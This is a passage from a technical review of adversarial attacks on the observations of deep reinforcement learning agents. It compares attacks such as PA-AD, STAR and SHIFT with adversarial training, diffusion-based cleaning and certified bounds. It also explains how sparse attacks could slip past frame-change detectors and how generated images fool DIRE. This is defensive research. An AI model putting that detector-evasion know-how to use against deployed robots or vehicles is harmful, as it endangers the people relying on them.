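Adversarial training helps, but the trained agents still lose between 58% and 68% of their return under attack. It also lowers their return without an attack by about 14% on Walker2d and HalfCheetah. On Walker2d, it reduces return by 630 points in each clean episode and raises it by 420 points in each attacked one. A defender who cared only about average return would need to expect attacks in at least 60% of episodes to benefit. On HalfCheetah, the threshold is about 25%.

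How robust an agent looks depends heavily on the attack used to test it. An ordinary Walker2d agent lost only 3% of its return to the maximal action difference attack, which follows gradients and doesn't plan, while a similar agent lost 82% to PA-AD. Adversarial training doesn't remove this problem. The adversary-trained Walker2d agent lost only 5% to SA-RL, a learned adversary of the kind that alternating training uses, but 68% to PA-AD.

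Alternating training needs about twice as many environment steps, because the agent and the adversary need separate ones. It has also been hard to combine with algorithms that reuse old experience, since the adversary learns from the behaviour of an agent that keeps changing. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* addresses both problems. The adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's, so the value of a state to the adversary is the negative of its value to the attacked agent. One value estimate can therefore serve both, and the adversary needs no separate training.

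To make this practical, the method replaces the single worst observation with a probability distribution that favours harmful observations, and it penalises the distribution for concentrating too much on a few of them. The agent then trains on observations drawn from this distribution, which acts as a "virtual" adversary and requires no extra steps in the environment.

### An adversary that leaves the task solvable

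An adversary that is too strong can ruin training. If the only way across is a narrow bridge, and the adversary hides everything while the agent is on it, no amount of practice will help. The agent stops receiving useful rewards, or learns to stay where it is.

Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, limit the adversary by how much return remains achievable. Let $Q^*_{clean}$ be the best return an agent could get from a state and action without an attack, $Q^*_{worst}$ the best it could get under the worst permitted attack, and $Q^*_\xi$ the best it could get under attack ξ. The attack is α-reward-preserving if

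$$Q^*_{\xi}(s,a)\ \ge\ Q^*_{worst}(s,a)+\alpha\big[Q^*_{clean}(s,a)-Q^*_{worst}(s,a)\big].$$

If the clean value is 100, the worst-case value is 20 and α is 0.6, a policy adapted to the attack must still be able to earn 68.

The choice of α also determines when the agent should prefer a safer route. As a made-up example, suppose the short bridge is worth 10 without an attack and −10 in the worst case, while the long one is worth 8 and 6. If the attack pushes values down to the permitted limit, α = 0.6 gives the short bridge 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 and the long one 7.2, so the agent takes the long one. At α = 0.9 the values are 8 and 7.8, so it takes the short one.

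Nobody knows these optimal values for a real robot, so the method estimates them from a slowly updated copy of the agent. A learned critic predicts the return for each perturbation size in the current state. The attacker tries 40 sizes, finds the largest that leaves enough return, and draws the actual size at random so that it rarely exceeds that limit. A separate gradient method chooses the direction of the perturbation.

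Schott, Gherbi and colleagues fine-tuned a HalfCheetah agent in this way for 30 million steps. Agents trained with one constant perturbation size did well at that size but much worse at others. Training with random sizes gave broader protection. The reward-preserving agent with α = 0.6 outperformed both kinds at every attack strength tested and kept a higher return without an attack.

These results come from three training runs per setting on a single robot task, HalfCheetah. It is also an easy test of the idea, because episodes never end early and the robot can usually recover from one bad moment. Hopper would be a more informative test.

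Reward-preserving training weakens the perturbation in critical states, where a strong one would make the task impossible, but attackers that perturb only a few steps look for those same states. Training can teach the agent to avoid such states where possible, but an agent that has to pass through them will have practised there only against weak perturbations.

### Concentrating on the readings that matter

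An adversary can also choose which sensor readings to perturb. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show this with a wheeled robot that has to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. A perturbation spread evenly over the robot's readings barely affected it, and it still reached the goal. When the same budget was concentrated on the readings for what lay ahead, the robot ran into hazards and never reached the goal.

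The STAR attack learns a mask that scales the perturbation of each reading. It is trained mainly to lower the victim's reward. It is also rewarded for making both the perturbation and the victim's response more predictable in each state, which is meant to concentrate the attack. Its perturbations rise and fall in a regular rhythm, possibly following the robot's stride, but it doesn't select a small number of steps to attack.

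Zhang, Duan and colleagues compared STAR with gradient attacks on two simulated four-legged robots trained with PPO. The rewards below are averages per step.

| Robot | ε | No attack | Random noise | Best gradient attack | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliengo | 0.025 | 0.941 | 0.927 | 0.674 | 0.622 |
| ANYmal | 0.1 | 1.141 | 1.128 | 0.782 | 0.714 |

STAR did the most damage to both robots, but its lead over the best gradient attack was much smaller than PA-AD's lead over maximal action difference on Walker2d. Aliengo was also unsteady without an attack, with a reported fall rate equivalent to one fall every 215 control steps, or about every two seconds.

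The researchers then continued training both robots under STAR's perturbations. The reward dropped when the attacks began and recovered as the robots adapted. After this training, Aliengo's median reward stayed above 0.83 under every attack they compared, up from between 0.65 and 0.8 before. ANYmal's stayed above 1.0, whereas before the training it fell below 0.95 under every attack except the single-step fast gradient one.

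The strength of the perturbations in this training is unclear, because the description of the defence gives ε = 0.1 for Aliengo and 0.025 for ANYmal, the reverse of the values in the attack experiments. Training a new STAR adversary against each defended robot would be a stricter test, since the new adversary could learn to exploit any weaknesses left by the first round of training.

### Cleaning the observation before the agent acts on it

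A cleaning defence tries to recover the true observation without changing the policy. *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (2025) combines three simple methods. One adds a little random noise to disrupt the perturbation. Another passes the observation through an autoencoder, a network that learned to compress and rebuild clean observations. The third keeps only the directions in which observations vary most. The agent acts on the average of the three results, so an error in one of them still shifts the final observation by a third of that error.

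Diffusion models do the same job more powerfully. They learn to turn noise into realistic data step by step, so they can also remove an attacker's perturbation. DMBP uses a diffusion model conditioned on the agent's recent history to rebuild the current state. DP-DQN, from *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, produces several guesses at the true state and pairs them with a policy trained to assume the worst about which one is right.

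Cleaning can protect an agent with little loss of return when there is no attack. In tests by Sun, Liu and colleagues, adding DMBP to a PPO agent left its unattacked Pong score at 21. Under a gradient attack, the agent scored −21 without DMBP and 20.8 with it. On Highway, a driving task with continuous actions, DMBP changed the unattacked score from 23.3 to 22.5, a difference much smaller than the spread between episodes. Under the maximal action difference attack, it raised the score from 2.7 to 16.8.

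DP-DQN also withstood PA-AD, a learned adversary. In Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, it scored 29.0 under attack with an ε of 15/255, several times larger than the usual Atari limits, compared with 34.1 for an undefended DQN agent that was not attacked. The cleaning works because PA-AD's noise leaves the cars where they were, so the model can still recover the real scene.

### When the attack changes what the image means

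Diffusion models can remove noise by producing a realistic image, but an attacker can also use one to produce a realistic image of the wrong scene. Sun, Liu and colleagues do this in their attack, SHIFT. They first train a diffusion model on clean recordings from the environment to generate the next image from the recent history. During the attack, the victim's Q-values guide each generated image towards one that makes the victim choose an action that is bad in the true state, while an autoencoder keeps the image realistic.

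One version, SHIFT-O, uses the true history and changes the current scene, for example by removing a pedestrian from a crosswalk. The other, SHIFT-I, uses the history the victim has been shown and builds a consistent but imaginary sequence, in which the car has already passed the crosswalk.

The next table gives average scores against five defences. An undefended DQN agent scores 21.0 in Pong and 34.1 in Freeway without an attack. "25%" means that SHIFT-O replaced at most a quarter of the observations.

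| Agent | Pong, SHIFT-O | Pong, SHIFT-O 25% | Pong, SHIFT-I | Freeway, SHIFT-O | Freeway, SHIFT-O 25% | Freeway, SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, no defence | −21.0 | −20.8 | −21.0 | 1.2 | 19.6 | 12.2 |
| SA-DQN | −21.0 | −20.8 | −20.8 | 19.4 | 27.6 | 19.4 |
| WocaR-DQN | −21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | 20.2 | 26.8 | 20.2 |
| CAR-DQN | −20.8 | −20.0 | −21.0 | 10.2 | 20.8 | 15.0 |
| DP-DQN | −20.6 | −9.2 | −21.0 | 21.8 | 28.0 | 10.6 |
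| DMBP | −14.0 | −9.8 | −20.6 | 22.0 | 31.0 | 19.2 |

In Pong, none of the defences held. The three regularised agents did no better than the undefended one, and the two cleaning defences helped only against SHIFT-O. In Freeway, most defences still prevented a good part of the damage, so the claim that SHIFT breaks all known defences is too strong. The figure of a more than 50% loss of reward also does not apply everywhere, since SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN kept more than half of the undefended agent's clean score in Freeway.

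Some of these failures occur because the observation lacks information the agent needs, not because the network is fragile. If an adversary erases a pedestrian from the camera image, driving on is the correct response to that image, and a human driver watching the same screen would do the same. Keeping the agent's actions stable under perturbations within ε can't recover the missing pedestrian. The agent would need another source of information, such as a second sensor or a memory of earlier images that lets it recognise the sudden disappearance as suspicious.

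Sun, Liu and colleagues also assume that the attacker has access to a clean copy of the environment, the true state at every moment, the victim's policy and the defence. The attacker can use the same diffusion model against different victims without retraining it, but must train a new one for each environment.

### What a certificate guarantees

A defence that withstands known attacks may fail against new ones. A certificate avoids this problem by proving a lower bound on the agent's return under every perturbation within a budget. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, describe certification as a way to end the cycle of new attacks and new defences.

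Some certificates cover single decisions. CARRL calculates a lower bound on each action's Q-value over every state within ε of the observation and takes the action with the highest bound. CROP calculates how large a perturbation must be to change the agent's chosen action.

Certificates for a whole episode usually rely on smoothing, which means adding random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every observation, even when nobody is attacking. The attacker's perturbation then only shifts the centre of the noise, and a small shift can't change the distribution of what the agent observes very much. Let p be a lower limit on the probability that the smoothed agent earns at least r points without an attack. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) derives a guarantee of the form

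$$\mathbb E[\text{return under attack}]\ \ge\ r\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\tau}{\sigma}\right),$$

where τ is the L2 size of all the perturbations in the episode taken together, Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and returns can't be negative. Suppose an agent earns at least 1,000 points 95% of the time. If τ equals σ, the guarantee is about 740 points. If τ is twice σ, it is about 360, and at four times σ it is only 9.

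The usual attacks are far stronger than that. On Hopper, an attacker who changes all 11 readings by 0.075 at each of 1,000 steps has a τ of about 7.9. Keeping the 740-point guarantee against this attacker would require noise with a standard deviation of 7.9, about a hundred times larger than the perturbation of any one reading, and no agent could walk with readings that noisy.

One reason for the weakness is that the certificate doesn't depend on the task. In the work behind this approach, Kumar and colleagues proved that the bound's worst-case attacker can use the entire budget on one number at the first time step. The bound therefore doesn't reflect that most moments in Pong don't matter.

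Li, Panda and Xiang extend these guarantees to a risk-averse measure of return, which for small β is approximately

$$\mathbb E[X]+\tfrac{\beta}{2}\mathrm{Var}[X],\qquad \beta<0,$$

where X is the return. If two policies have the same average, the one with less variation scores higher. They found that training an agent to be risk-averse generally raised its certified return, especially for large budgets. Making it too cautious eventually lowered the guarantee, because the policy gave up too much reward. They describe this as the first attempt to improve the certificates of trained policies, although *CAMP in the Odyssey* had already presented a method for maximising the certified perturbation size.

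### Small changes at every step or large changes at a few

Most defences assume that the attacker can perturb every observation, but only by a limited amount. The antagonist attacks at only a few steps, with no stated limit on the size of each perturbation. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* treats work on attack timing as a separate line of research because that work aims at efficiency or stealth.

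Under the same ε, the worst attack on a few steps can't do more damage than the worst attack on every step, because an attacker who may perturb every observation can choose to perturb only a few. If a regularised policy keeps the same action throughout B(s), a few-step attacker can't change that action.

The difference matters when an attacker can make larger changes by perturbing fewer steps. If the L2 budget τ for the whole episode is fixed, an attacker who concentrates it on N of L steps can make each perturbation $\sqrt{L/N}$ times larger. In a 1,000-step Hopper episode, an attacker who perturbs only one step could change every reading by about 2.4 instead of 0.075. Regularisation within 0.075 doesn't guarantee robustness to a change that large. A certificate for the total budget holds however the attacker divides τ between steps, but its guarantee is too weak to be much use for a budget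 of this size.

Li, Pan and Cambria tested Deep-Attack, which attacks only some steps, against adversarial training. The 25% version of SHIFT-O made the defended SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN agents lose almost every point in Pong but left them with about 27 points in Freeway. But a quarter of an episode can be hundreds of steps, while the antagonist attacks only three per life cycle. SHIFT also times its attacks by a fixed rule based on the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values, so a learned schedule might do more damage with fewer steps.

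The 25% version of SHIFT-I replaces the victim's observation at every step, because it keeps showing generated images between its "attacks" to maintain the imaginary sequence. It is therefore not a sparse attack in the sense used here. The constant replacement may be why it did as much damage as the full version in Pong, and more against several agents in Freeway.

A more direct experiment would train an antagonist against SA-DQN, an adversary-trained agent and a cleaned agent, allowing one to five attack steps and varying the perturbation size ε. This would show how large a perturbation must be for a few well-chosen attack steps to defeat each defence.

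Detectors also miss some attacks. Sun, Liu and colleagues tested two detectors that measure how much the image changes from one observation to the next. With an ε of 15/255, both detected PA-AD, projected gradient descent and MinBest, a gradient attack that lowers the score of the victim's preferred action. At 1/255, they still detected MinBest but missed PA-AD and projected gradient descent. Both detectors also missed SHIFT. All of these attacks perturbed every observation.

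The first detector raises an alarm only after three abnormal changes in a row. An isolated attack step creates at most two, one when the false image appears and one when the true image returns. An attacker who leaves a few clean steps between attacks would therefore never trigger it, however large the perturbation. The second detector, CUSUM, adds up the amount by which each change exceeds an allowance of 1.5 and raises an alarm when the total passes 3. A single change of more than 4.5 is enough to trigger the alarm, so CUSUM could catch a rare but large perturbation.

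DIRE, a detector for images made by diffusion models, identified over 95% of ordinary generated images but less than 5% of SHIFT's. Its classifier was trained only on clean images and ordinary generated ones, so a defender who had examples of SHIFT's images might do better.

### Is the worst case worth defending against?

Many of these tests give the attacker the victim's network and unlimited access to its observations. Andam and colleagues object that real attackers rarely have this much access. If so, defending against the worst case may sacrifice performance unnecessarily, such as the 630 points lost on Walker2d episodes without an attack.

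A powerful attacker gives an upper bound on the damage only if the attack is proven to be optimal or the bound is certified. PA-AD and SA-RL find only the best attack that their training happens to reach, so the damage could be worse than their results show. For example, the adversary-trained Walker2d agent's loss was 5% under SA-RL but 68% under PA-AD. These results therefore don't support the usual argument that an agent that still works when the attacker knows everything should also work when the attacker knows less.

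The bound also applies only to the perturbations it allows. In Pong, an attacker with no access to the network could reduce SA-DQN's score to −21 by shifting the picture, a lower score than many white-box attacks achieve within a small ε. Full access to the network strengthens an attacker, but a small ε restricts what it can change, so testing against white-box attacks within that limit doesn't cover every simpler attack.

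*Beyond Worst-case Attacks* responds to the objection by training several policies, none of which is worse than another against every attack, and choosing between them during deployment according to the rewards they earn. The agent then doesn't have to act as if the strongest adversary were always present, but it does need feedback on its rewards during deployment. Sun, Liu and colleagues report that training takes more than 20 hours on the relatively simple MuJoCo tasks, which they consider too slow to extend the method to images without further changes. Choosing a policy from recent rewards also takes time, and an attack that needs only one step on Hopper could be over before the agent has any reason to switch.
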